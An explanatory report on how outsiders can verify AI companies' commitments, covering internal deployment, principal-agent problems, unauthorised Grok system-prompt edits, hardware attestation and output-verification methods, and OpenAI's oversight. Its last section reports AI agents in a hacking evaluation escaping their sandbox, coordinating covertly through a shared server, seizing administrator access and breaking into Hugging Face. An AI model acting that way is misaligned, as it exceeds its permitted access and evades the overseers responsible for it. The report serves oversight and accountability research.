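# Verifying AI commitments when subordinate teams control deployment

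## How a promise made at the top depends on the people below

Verifying an AI commitment means checking whether a company or state is keeping its promise to test, restrict, supervise or withdraw an AI system. This is difficult partly for technical reasons and partly because the person who makes a promise in an organisation is seldom the one who carries it out. Chief executives and ministers announce what will happen to an AI system, while engineers, evaluators, contractors and military users decide what runs.

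A promise from November 2026 shows how many people it can take to keep one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced a trial waiting period. For 14 days after Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the state of the art, it will not use that model in research meant to make the next generation more capable. Security and safety research may go ahead during that time, once the company has confirmed the model is safe to use internally, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report on the essay.

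Keeping the promise depends on work that Amodei does not do himself. The team that trains the model has to record when training ended, so that the 14 days have a definite start. The team that runs finished models has to keep the new one away from most of the company. Somebody has to decide that it is safe enough for the exempted work. Every research group has to keep using the older model and sort its own projects honestly into capabilities work and safety work. The staff in charge of Anthropic's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) have to make sure that no agent uses the new model by default. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites the company's own figure of about 30,000 agents working on research and engineering at any one time in August 2026.

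### Terms

A *commitment* is a stated promise by a company or state about what it will or will not do with AI systems, such as the 14-day rule. An *assurance* is a statement, with or without evidence, that the company or state is keeping a commitment. If Anthropic announced that it had observed the waiting period, that would be an assurance, and a reader would still have to ask what evidence supported it. A *subordinate team* is any group below the leadership that can change, run or withdraw an AI system, including contractors and customer units such as an army command that operates a purchased model.

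*Deployment* is putting an AI system to use, whether for the public, for a customer or inside the developer. *Internal deployment* is use of an AI system inside the company that develops it, often before any public release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it more narrowly, as making a system available exclusively to the developing organisation. The wider sense is more useful for checking promises, because a model on sale to the public may also run inside the company with different safeguards and permissions. Promises about release do not restrict internal use. For example, the pause reported in Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* covers general releases, and by itself does not limit what staff do with the unreleased models. An Anthropic spokesperson quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic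 and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* acknowledged that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". In 2026, OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment.

A *deployment inventory* is a complete list of the places where a model runs, with its version, settings and responsible owner. Such a list gets long quickly. When Anthropic brought back its model Fable 5 in July 2026, its announcement, *Redeploying Fable 5*, listed four of the company's own products and three outside cloud services (AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry). A full inventory would also include internal uses, test copies and whatever customers had built on the model.

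### The principal–agent problem

In economics, the principal–agent problem is the difficulty of getting an agent to act as instructed when the agent has other incentives and knows more than the principal, who gives the instructions. Michael Jensen and William Meckling gave the classic account in 1976, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) restates it. Delegation carries three costs: the principal's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on bonding (giving guarantees of good conduct), and the residual loss from whatever the agent still does differently from what the principal would have chosen. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) applies the theory to AI systems and notes that monitoring and bonding reduce the residual loss but don't eliminate it.

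The trouble comes in two forms. With *hidden action*, the principal cannot see what the agent does. A researcher at Anthropic might query the new model on day nine without any manager noticing. With *hidden information*, the agent knows something relevant that the principal doesn't. The same researcher might know that a project filed under safety will mostly make the next model a better programmer. Better surveillance helps a good deal with hidden action but much less with hidden information, since a manager could log every query and still misjudge the project's purpose.

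Amodei is the principal in relation to his teams, but he is also an agent for legislators, investors and the public, who see less of him than he sees of his staff. In the same essay he said that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model from November to January. In *Same Song, New Ticker*, the sceptical software blog Tech Trenches asks how outsiders would know, given that none of them saw the original date or will see the day training starts.

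AI agents now form another layer below the staff, and writers disagree about how well the theory fits them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* holds that an artificial agent has no interests of its own, so divergence comes from other sources, such as instructions that nobody can write out completely. For example, an agent closes customer tickets unresolved because it was told to resolve them quickly. Pistillo and colleagues instead treat a misaligned agent, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, as a kind of insider threat. On either view, anyone checking a commitment faces the problem of hidden action. According to figures that Anthropic disclosed voluntarily and that Pistillo and colleagues use, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, or one or two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of those, which is at most about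 one in a million of all transcripts.

### Three failures that look alike

Suppose a leak reveals that the 14-day rule was breached on day nine, when someone at Anthropic used the new model to design experiments for its successor. The breach could have come about in at least three ways.

In one scenario, the leadership did not mean the promise. It wrote the rule for legislators and shareholders and never turned it into an instruction to staff, or it made the safety exemption so broad that any project would qualify. Tech Trenches suspects something like this, and points out that the company alone decides which work counts as safety and which as capabilities.

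In another case, the leadership meant to keep the promise, but a team disobeyed. The researchers understood the instruction, but they had a deadline and expected nobody to check.

A team may also break a promise because it did not know of the rule or could not carry it out. The notice might never have reached a contractor, or an automated pipeline might always load the newest model while the one engineer who could change the setting is on leave. A whole company can also be unable to carry out a rule. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic announced that it would have to switch both models off for all customers, in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog the next day. *Anthropic Restores Fable 5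 and Mythos*, an article in the trade publication UC Today, explains that Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality across its commercial service. The company could comply by shutting off access for everyone, which was much more than the order required. If a chief executive had instead promised to block only foreign nationals, the teams could not have kept that promise.

In all three histories, outsiders see the same thing, a model in use on day nine. Explanations offered afterwards don't distinguish the histories either, because an honest leader whose team disobeyed and a dishonest leader will both blame the team. Most of the evidence that could distinguish them dates from before the breach: whether a dated instruction exists, who received it, and whether the team had the tools and time to follow it. It also helps to know what the leaders did when they first learned of the problem.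 Nearly all of this evidence is in the company's own files.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A legal penalty for false statements gives an insincere leader a reason to stop making them. Internal monitoring and discipline work on a disobedient team. Neither does much for a contractor who never received the notice. That contractor needs the notice or, better still, software that blocks the model from loading before day 15. Some cases will not fit neatly into one category. A leader who makes a promise without asking whether anyone can carry it out is not quite lying, but the team is hardly to blame for the resulting failure.

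### Two calculations

A promise that depends on many teams is fragile even if everyone means well. The figures below illustrate how fragile, but they are not estimates for any real company. They assume that each team's compliance is independent of the others' and that each item in a sample is a separate random draw.

Let 30 teams each have to comply, and let each do so with probability 0.98. The probability that all of them comply is

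0.98^30 ≈ 0.55,

or about 55%. A leader could say truthfully that every team is 98% reliable and have little better than an even chance of keeping the promise. To bring the whole up to 95%, each team would have to reach about 99.8%.

The assumption that teams fail independently is questionable. Real teams share managers, mailing lists and software, so they tend to fail together. The chance of full compliance would be 98% if their failures always coincided, and 40% (1 − 30 × 0.02) if no two teams ever failed at once. The 55% lies between these extremes, and a more realistic figure would require knowing how the teams are connected.

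The other calculation concerns an inspector who cannot examine everything. Suppose 5% of deployments break a rule, and the inspector picks 59 at random. Each pick has a 0.95 chance of being clean, so the probability of finding at least one violation is

1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 0.95.

If 5% of deployments break the rule, an inspector must sample at least 59 to have a 95% chance of finding a violation. That number hardly changes whether the company has two thousand deployments or two million, which is good news for inspection. But the inspector has to recognise violations, and one who misses half of them has only about a 78% chance of finding any in a sample of that size. Violations also have to be fairly common. If one deployment in a thousand breaks the rule, the sample has to grow to nearly 3,000. Sampling is therefore a weak way to check a promise of the form "we will never", which a single breach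 is enough to break.

A larger sample can't fix a worse problem: the inspector samples only from the deployment inventory, and the inventory may be incomplete. Suppose a company has 1,000 deployments, 50 of them break the rule (the same 5% as before), and those 50 are missing from the inventory. The chance of finding a violation then falls from 95% to zero, even if the inspector checks all 950 listed deployments.

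The missing deployments could well be the bad ones, because the teams under inspection usually supply the list. A team evading a rule has a reason to leave its deployment off, and a team that has never heard of the rule may not know the list exists. Pistillo and colleagues cite an assessment that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments, which would have no owner to list them. To find unlisted deployments, an inspector needs a source independent of the list, such as electricity use, cloud bills or a record of what the company's chips were doing. If the listed deployments account for only 90% of the computing work, something else is using the other 10%.

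### From claims to evidence

Around 2019, how outsiders could check an AI developer became a distinct research question. Researchers held a workshop on it that April, and a year later Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), with authors from OpenAI, Google and several universities among others, published the result in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. Companies had been issuing ethics principles that bound nobody, and the report called for *verifiable claims* instead, meaning statements that are specific enough to be false and can be checked against evidence. It proposed ten mechanisms. Four were institutional (outside audits, exercises in which testers attack a system, rewards for reporting flaws, and shared records of incidents). Three concerned software, including audit trails, and three concerned hardware, including secure chips and precise measurement of computing power. The report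 warned that some important claims could not be verified, and that verification alone would not make development responsible. OpenAI's summary listed questions the report was meant to help answer, including a user's about privacy, a regulator's about an accident, an academic's about risks, and a developer's about its competitors. The list did not include a chief executive's question about what her own staff are running. The sequel, *Frontier AI Auditing* by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), comes closer to that question, since it asks auditors to examine internal deployment and how a company makes its safety decisions, as well as the models it sells.

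The evidence for an assurance comes in four kinds, which differ in whom the outsider has to trust.

A leader's word is the weakest assurance, though she can strengthen it by making it riskier for herself to lie. Jensen and Meckling call this bonding. Tech Trenches, though scornful, accepts that Anthropic did delay something, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. But a leader can only vouch for what she knows, and if her team has kept information from her, her sincere statement can still be wrong.

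Internal records cover more of what happens at lower levels of the company. For the 14-day rule, they would include the date training ended, the list of people with access to the model, and the logs of which jobs loaded it. A company could use these records to catch a team that disobeyed, and often to see that another team had never received the instruction. But the people who keep the logs may be the ones who broke the rule, and outsiders normally see at most a summary.

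Outside inspection lets someone who does not work for the leadership examine the records, either a visiting auditor or an assessor embedded in the company. How much this adds depends on access. In a 2026 report, Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they regard as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out any deception large enough to matter, but they consider the top two levels not yet feasible. A conclusion that was correct on the day of the audit may also become misleading within days or weeks, because staff keep changing the systems. An audit in the first week of a 14-day embargo, for example, would not cover the second week.

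Technical proof requires the least trust in people. For instance, a computer's hardware can sign a report of the software it has loaded, so an outsider trusts the chip and its maker rather than the team operating the computer. Such a proof covers only the machines that produce it, so the gap in the inventory remains. It also shows only what a machine did, while the 14-day rule depends on why the model was run. On day nine, the new model may run for safety research but not for capabilities research, and the two jobs could load identical software. A promise that the model would not run at all outside a named cluster before day 15 would be much easier to prove. Anthropic has begun to require tightly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, according to Mynavi News, and this would help with such a promise.

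## Staff changes to live systems at Microsoft and xAI, and proof of what is running

In late 2022, Microsoft was testing a new Bing chatbot in India. It had agreed with OpenAI that a joint Deployment Safety Board would review powerful new models before release. A former OpenAI researcher said colleagues told him that the board had not approved the Indian test, and some of them believed the chatbot contained an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI did not announce until March 2023. If they were right, a product team gave the public access to a model before the board knew about it.

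### Who knew about the India test

The first public signs of a problem came from users. Fortune (2023) reported that one complained about the chatbot in November 2022, three months before The New York Times published on its front page a conversation in which the same bot declared its love for a columnist. Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020. A senior manager said he had not known of the testers' complaints.

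The allegation about the safety board came from Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI and resigned in April 2024. The New York Times published it that June, in a report that the NZ Herald also carried. Kokotajlo said that the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the product more widely. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, but Microsoft reportedly confirmed the test later.

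Kokotajlo was talking about the safety board, not OpenAI's board of directors, which had the power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and found out separately. Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Microsoft had run the test without the safety board's approval, according to a summary by Windows Central. Altman did not tell the directors, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, another summary of her work. In Hagey's account, they learned of the test by accident, when an employee stopped one of them in a corridor after a long board meeting. The exact date is unclear, but it must have been before they briefly removed Altman in November 2023, because CryptoRank's report on testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI lists the Indian deployment among the warning signs that led to his removal. Campbell, a witness in that case, thought the model itself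 posed no major risk, but she objected because she wanted safety processes "we know are being followed reliably".

It is unclear whether the Bing team knew the rule and ignored it or thought that a limited test did not count as a release. Microsoft wrote in a 2023 description of its safety policies that the review came before a model's "first release or downstream deployment", and an engineer could honestly wonder whether a small experiment in one country was either. It is also unclear which body should have given the approval. Microsoft dated the joint board's processes to 2021 in the same document, but Shaw said that a predecessor of the board had approved the first GPT-4 product in early 2023. A dated instruction to the Bing team would settle much of this, but nobody has published one.

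The safety board's response is more telling. If Kokotajlo is right, the board let the rollout continue after learning that a team had skipped its review, and a product team could reasonably conclude from this that the review was optional.

Microsoft also stated in its 2023 document that the companies had used the review process for several frontier models, "including GPT-4". That could be true even if an early GPT-4 had answered users in India before the review. An assurance that a review happened is of little use without the dates of the review and of first use.

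Microsoft also could not have undone all of the chatbot's effects by withdrawing it. The commentator thezvi argues in *OpenAI #12* that the experiment's results entered the training data of later models, plausibly with permanent effects.

### Three changes to Grok

Staff can also change what a model does without replacing or retraining it, by editing its *system prompt*, the standing instructions it receives before any user's message. In 2025, Musk's company xAI had three public failures with the system prompt for Grok, its chatbot, which answers users on the social network X.

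In February, users who asked Grok for its instructions found a line telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin wrote that an employee had added the line without asking anyone for confirmation, and that the company removed it once users pointed it out. The censorship was brief, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. So at that time one employee could change the live prompt alone.

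The May failure was more conspicuous. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody edited the prompt of the bot that replies on X to make it give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then spent several hours inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into answers to unrelated questions. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that users noticed this too. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI said that the change was unauthorised and violated its policies. Whoever made the edit had bypassed the company's existing review process for prompt changes, and Neowin (2025) noted that xAI did not say who that was. According to The Decoder (2025), xAI also left open whether the same edit caused Grok's remarks questioning the death toll of the Holocaust.

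In response, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, where the public could comment on every change. It also promised to add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review, and to set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed.

Less than two months later, Grok was praising Hitler. xAI said on 12 July that the cause was an update to code upstream of the bot. According to xAI, the update brought outdated instructions back into use, including one to match the tone of the post Grok was answering, so Grok copied extremist posts. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI said it noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July, and it switched the function off that afternoon. It later removed the outdated code and published a new prompt.

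Sources disagree about how to classify the July failure. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, an essay for the research organisation GovAI, Chan treats it as another unauthorised change. xAI attributes it to an update and doesn't blame a rogue employee. If xAI is right, the change came through the normal route, and tighter control over who may edit the prompt would not have prevented it.

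The promises have had mixed results since then. xAI published the prompts. In early July, readers of the repository could see a new line that encouraged politically incorrect claims so long as they were well substantiated, but nobody outside the company had the power to stop it. xAI deleted the line after the scandal. The monitoring team, if it was in place by July, did not prevent a failure that lasted longer than the one in May. On the review of changes, Chan points out that xAI's risk management framework of 20 August 2025 describes no measures to prevent unauthorised changes to the system prompt. xAI may have such measures, but it left them out of the document where an outsider would look first.

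Outsiders also cannot tell whether the employee who edited the prompt in May acted alone or on a superior's orders, because the access logs and messages that would show this belong to xAI.

### Why a published prompt is not proof

The prompt file on GitHub is a copy. The live service reads its instructions from xAI's own machines, and no technical mechanism keeps the two the same. Someone could change the live prompt without updating the public file, by accident or on purpose. The company could also test a different prompt on a tenth of its users.

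Even when the two files are identical, the model may receive more text than the public file contains. Software adds the date, the conversation, search results and often further instructions to its input. The July fault came from this software.

Asking Grok for its instructions worked in February, but the method is unreliable because a model can produce a plausible but false prompt, and the real prompt can include an instruction not to reveal it. In May, Grok produced text that purported to be its instructions to accept the genocide claim as real, but the text may not have been accurate. An outsider could instead send the published prompt to the same model through xAI's paid interface and compare the answers with Grok's answers on X. A large difference would be suspicious, though search results or ordinary randomness could also cause it.

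### How Apple proves which software is running

Apple had to solve a similar problem to protect users' privacy. Its Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, runs AI features that need a larger model than a phone can hold. Apple promised that nobody, including its own staff, could read what users sent. It built the system so that a phone can check what software a server is running before sending it anything.

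The check begins with a *measurement*, which is a hash of the software. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and changing one character produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. When an Apple server starts, each stage hashes the next piece of software before running it, and protected hardware keeps the results where later software can't rewrite them.

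*Remote attestation* is a signed report from a computer's hardware that identifies the software the computer has loaded. In Apple's servers, a separate security processor called the Secure Enclave signs the report with a private key that never leaves the chip. The report contains measurements of the loaded software and a public key for encrypting messages to that server. Apple also issues each server a certificate before putting it into service, so that a phone can tell a genuine Secure Enclave from a program imitating one.

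A phone that receives such a report has a string of characters and needs to know whether the software behind it is respectable. For this Apple keeps a *transparency log*, a public list of the hashes of all the software that it allows on these servers. The log is append-only: Apple can add an entry but cannot remove or alter an old one unnoticed. Logs of this kind usually store their entries in a Merkle tree. The log hashes the entries, then hashes the hashes in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until one hash at the top depends on everything below it. To prove that an entry is in the tree, the log has to supply only one neighbouring hash for each level. For n entries that comes to about

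log₂ n hashes,

so in a log of a million entries the proof takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes if each hash has 32. A similar proof shows that today's log contains yesterday's unchanged. The main trick left to a dishonest operator is to show different logs to different people, and to catch that, readers have to compare what they received.

The phone then checks the certificate, the signature and the log, and doesn't send the request if any of them fails. If they all pass, it encrypts the request with the public key in the signed report, so only a server that has passed the checks can decrypt it. If an Apple engineer loads unlisted software onto a server, that server therefore receives no readable requests. If no device checked the log, its accuracy would depend on the staff, as the accuracy of xAI's GitHub page does.

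Apple also removed the usual ways of changing a server while it is running. Administrators have no remote command line or debugging mode that would let them alter the software after it has been measured. To help outsiders look for mistakes, Apple has committed to publishing the software behind each log entry within 90 days, supplies tools for running it on an ordinary Mac, and offers up to a million dollars for finding the most serious flaws. The 90-day window is a weakness because outsiders can see at once that something has changed but may have to wait to find out what.

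### Covering the weights, the prompt and the filters together

For an AI commitment the measurement has to include everything that shapes the answers: the program that runs the model, the *weights* (the numbers that the model learned in training), the system prompt, and the *safety filters*, which are usually smaller models that block dangerous requests or replies. A developer could hash each of these and then hash the results together:

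M = H( H(code), H(weights), H(prompt), H(filters) ),

where H is the hash function and M is the value that goes into the log. A change to any one of them changes M. The filter's settings have to be inside H(filters), because a filter with its threshold turned down to zero is still the same filter. The code matters as well, since it determines whether every reply passes through the filter at all.

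Hashing a terabyte of weights at two gigabytes a second takes a little over eight minutes, and a server has to do it only when it loads the model, so the size of the weights is a fairly small obstacle. But a large model runs across many graphics chips, and those have to take part in the attestation too. Nvidia has offered a mode for this since its H100 generation.

The developer can log a hash of the weights while keeping the weights private, or let an auditor inspect them and confirm the hash. If the developer logs a hash of a confidential prompt, an outsider could guess the text and test each guess against the log. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the prompt before hashing it. For the parts of a prompt that change with each conversation, the developer would log the template and the code that fills it in.

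If Grok had worked this way on 14 May, an employee who edited the prompt at 3:15 would have changed M, and no log entry would have matched the new value. Any software that required a match would have rejected Grok's replies, so the bot would have stopped answering. If the employee had also managed to add an entry to the log, anybody watching the log could have seen it within minutes. xAI could also have made its promise of review checkable by requiring a second person's digital signature on every entry before clients accepted it. A missing signature would prove that nobody had signed off the change, although a signature wouldn't prove that the reviewer had read it.

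The July update would have gone through. xAI released it in the ordinary way, so it would have had a log entry, and investigators would at least have known exactly when it went live and what it replaced.

Grok also has no equivalent of Apple's phone, which can refuse to connect to a server. People read Grok's replies on X, which merged with xAI in March 2025 and so is not independent of it. One possible remedy is for an attested server to sign each reply, and for an independent program in the reader's browser to check the signature.

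xAI had no such arrangement in 2025. Chan suggests that a developer's safety framework could state an intention to introduce hardware-signed attestation, so that outsiders can verify that the live prompt matches the published one. He warns that attestation might slow the service down, and thinks developers may be more willing to accept the slowdown if they know their competitors are doing the same.

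### What attestation leaves out

A valid attestation shows that particular files are on a machine. It does not show whether those files produce good behaviour, so a harmful prompt in the log would pass every check.

Nor does it reveal what the work is for, so it could not settle whether Anthropic was keeping its 14-day rule.

Attestation covers only the machines that take part in it. A developer could run every public server under the scheme and keep an unattested cluster for internal use. A phone's check of the servers it contacts would not detect that cluster, because the phone never connects to it. Finding the cluster takes the same independent evidence as finding a deployment that is missing from an inventory. Proposals to verify AI agreements between states have the same problem.

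The hardware can be compromised too. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses a device costing less than a thousand dollars, placed between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted the keys that sign attestations on up-to-date Intel machines, which let them forge valid reports. The attack requires physical access to the server, so it is less worrying for a cloud customer concerned about hackers than for someone trying to verify the conduct of the company that owns the data centre. Apple tries to limit this risk in Private Cloud Compute by imaging the components during manufacture, sealing the servers and having an outside observer watch further checks at the data centre. Users still depend on Apple for the chips, the certificates and the phones.

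### Checking the answers instead of the machine

Other research reduces this dependence on hardware by checking whether an answer could have come from the model and prompt the provider claims to use.

Of the ways to check which model is running, statistical testing needs the least cooperation from the company. Gao, Liang and Guestrin's *Model Equality Testing* compared answers from companies that sell access to Meta's openly published Llama models with answers from the original weights. For 11 of the 31 services tested, the answers followed a different distribution. The method needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison, and the public has none for a closed model like Grok.

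The check becomes much more accurate if the provider helps. *TOPLOC*, published by Jack Min Ong and colleagues in 2025, describes a method in which the provider saves a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations as it writes, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A verifier who has the weights runs the claimed prompt and the finished answer through the model, which is faster than generating the answer again, and compares the resulting fingerprint with the saved one. In the paper's experiments, this caught every substituted model, altered prompt and reduction in numerical precision, with no false alarms.

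Adam Karvonen and colleagues, in *DiFR*, also from 2025, showed that the text of the answer can serve as evidence by itself. A language model gives every possible next token a score, z, and then chooses with some randomness. One common way to do this is to add a random number, g, to each score and take the highest total:

chosen token = the token i with the largest z_i / T + g_i,

where T, the temperature, controls how much the randomness matters. If the provider reveals the seed that generated the random numbers, the choice is no longer random for the verifier. The same weights and prompt should give the same token, except where a rounding difference between two chips tips a near-tie. In their tests, 300 tokens were enough to separate an honest provider almost perfectly from one that had stored the weights in a cheaper four-bit form.

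An invented example shows why a few hundred tokens can be enough. Suppose rounding makes 2% of an honest provider's tokens differ from the verifier's, and an altered prompt raises that to 10%. In 300 tokens, the verifier would expect 6 mismatches from the honest provider and 30 from a provider using the altered prompt. If mismatches are independent, the honest count has a standard deviation of about 2.4, so 30 would be roughly ten standard deviations above the expected 6.

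However, a secret instruction about one topic might barely change most other answers, so the verifier would have to sample conversations that it affects. For a bot like Grok, the verifier would also need the posts and search results the model saw when it answered. Someone also has to hold the weights, and for a closed model that means an auditor the developer trusts or a sealed machine. These methods catch a provider that misreports how it produced an answer. Like attestation, they don't detect a model that a team runs privately without submitting its answers for checking.

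### Evidence that a model follows its specification

An outsider needs a statement of how the right software should behave to check whether it also behaves as promised. Some developers publish one, called a *model specification* or spec, though only OpenAI and Anthropic had done so when Chan wrote his essay. He proposes that developers also publish evidence that their models follow their specs. Otherwise, people may trust models that don't follow them, and a company could respond to public criticism by rewriting its spec without changing the model.

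He divides the evidence into two sorts. *Behavioural evidence* comes from observing the model in tests or in use, and is currently patchy. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3 Codex, the safety report that accompanies the model, covers destructive actions on data but doesn't clearly test whether the model stops to ask for approval when it should. Tests can also miss what happens in extremely long conversations, and a single bad incident may be a fluke or a sign of a wider problem. *Process evidence* concerns what the developer does to keep the model behaving as intended, such as who is responsible for the spec and how the company guards against unauthorised changes to the prompt.

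Chan wants a system card to give a test result for every behaviour in the spec, or explain why there isn't one. Developers would keep measuring these behaviours after release and publish the results, perhaps on a live dashboard. They would also report each serious violation, including its severity, how they investigated it, what they fixed and how they changed their procedures, and keep these reports together where people can find them. For xAI, this would have put the February, May and July failures on one page, with the promises made after each. Developers would also describe the procedures they intend to follow and those they have put in place. A mismatch may have an innocent explanation, but an unexplained one suggests that the company isn't trying very hard.

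Existing rules require only parts of this. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers submit their specs to the EU's AI Office and may also have to document how well a model follows the parts of its spec that concern the most serious risks. US federal buyers can ask a vendor what it has done that affects a model's factual accuracy.

Chan acknowledges several weaknesses in his proposals. Most of the evidence would come from the developers, who might misreport it or make honest mistakes. Adherence rates may be hard to interpret, since nobody knows whether 98% is much better than 95%, and two companies may test the same behaviour in different ways. A published spec is also unlikely to mention objectionable behaviour that somebody built in deliberately, such as a hidden loyalty. A duty to report failures could even make specs worse, because companies would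 have a reason to promise less or to word their promises more vaguely.

He also asks whether businesses that build on a model should publish their own specs. These businesses can change the model's behaviour with a prompt or further training, and a firm that sells a legal assistant knows better than the original developer how it should answer legal questions.

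## OpenAI's safety oversight and the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's safety promises carry more legal weight than most, because two states negotiated some of them. In October 2025 OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company with shareholders and a public purpose written into its charter. It needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware to allow the change, and they obtained 20 concessions in return. Nine months later, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI discovered its role a week after the attack ended.

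### What OpenAI promised the two states

Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers at two advocacy groups who regard the restructuring as a loss for the public, reviewed each provision of the agreements. The lawyers consider the most important concession to be that, on safety and security matters, the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and not the financial interests of stockholders. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

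The nonprofit's board also has a Safety and Security Committee, which oversees how the corporation handles safety when it develops and deploys models. The committee can halt a release or require the corporation to reduce a risk. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the nonprofit's board but may observe the corporation's meetings. The corporation has to supply the nonprofit with staff and resources free of charge.

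Kolter has given the best public evidence that the committee uses its powers. On 12 May 2026 he testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. He said it had also asked for more information before its final review on many other occasions, which also caused delays, and that nobody had pushed back. His testimony is more credible than a press release because a false statement under oath is riskier, but the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed or why.

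However, the testimony was about releases, and somebody has to bring a model to the committee before its release date. The committee may hear about trouble in an internal test only if somebody below it thinks it is worth reporting. It may also have less power over tests. According to Not For Private Gain, the committee has a contractual right to approve the corporation's actions on safety and security, but OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which actions it covers. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the committee could have stopped the evaluation that led to the break-in.

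Many of the other provisions are equally hard to check. The campaigners marked five of the 20 provisions they list as compliant. They marked another eight as only "presumed compliant", mostly because they had seen no sign of a breach. They marked the mission-only duty as potentially noncompliant because of the July incident and others, and had similar doubts about the duty to supply staff. In September 2026 they found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help it oversee the corporation. The committee's members were part-time directors, and every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board. The committee may have help that OpenAI hasn't mentioned. But Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

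### Warnings in May and June

The test was ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well a model can find and use security flaws in software. OpenAI ran it without the filters that stop customers from using its models for hacking, to measure the models' full ability. It intended each agent to have no access to the internet or to other agents.

Most of what outsiders know about the staff's decisions comes from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026 and a shorter companion piece, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate the findings. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) provides a partial check. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' transcripts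 and messages. They looked almost entirely at 7 to 13 July, and OpenAI's own investigation was outside their scope. The public depends on OpenAI's account of what the staff knew in May and June.

On 12 May, the day Kolter testified, an agent in a training run left a note on a shared internal server asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found the note and left their own, and the server became what OpenAI calls a message board. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the board, and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. The people running the training could presumably have stopped it at that point. OpenAI does not name the internal team or say whether that team told the people running the training, the Safety and Security Committee or anyone else.

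A clearer warning came on 27 June, when a security tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and worked out that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that stopping the run "was not required". The attack on Hugging Face began two weeks later. OpenAI does not say who received the advice, or whether the on-call staff could have stopped the run on their own authority.

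The responders apparently didn't know that agents had taken administrator control of the server the day before, since OpenAI reports finding evidence of this only on 5 July. The scanning may not have worried them more because the agents' task in ExploitGym is to hack software, so a security alarm during a run can look like a sign that the test is working. OpenAI concedes that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes more bluntly from the technical report that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

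The staff's incentives may have mattered too. Let C be the cost of stopping a run, L the loss from a breach, and p the probability that continuing leads to a breach. Stopping is worthwhile if

p × L > C, or equivalently p > C / L.

Suppose, using invented figures, that stopping a run costs OpenAI $1 million, while a breach would cost OpenAI $20 million and outsiders another $180 million. A responder who counts only the company's losses would stop the run if the chance of a breach was above 5%, while one who counts everyone's losses would stop it above 0.5%. The lower threshold fits the mission-only duty better, since the mission concerns humanity in general and not OpenAI's finances. But the duty binds directors, so an on-call engineer would act on it only if someone had turned it into a rule about when to stop a run.

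### The restart on 7 July

On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the server and it went down. Responders investigated the next day and found that agents had gained administrator access. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weakness they had found. A rebuilt server was running early on 6 July, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

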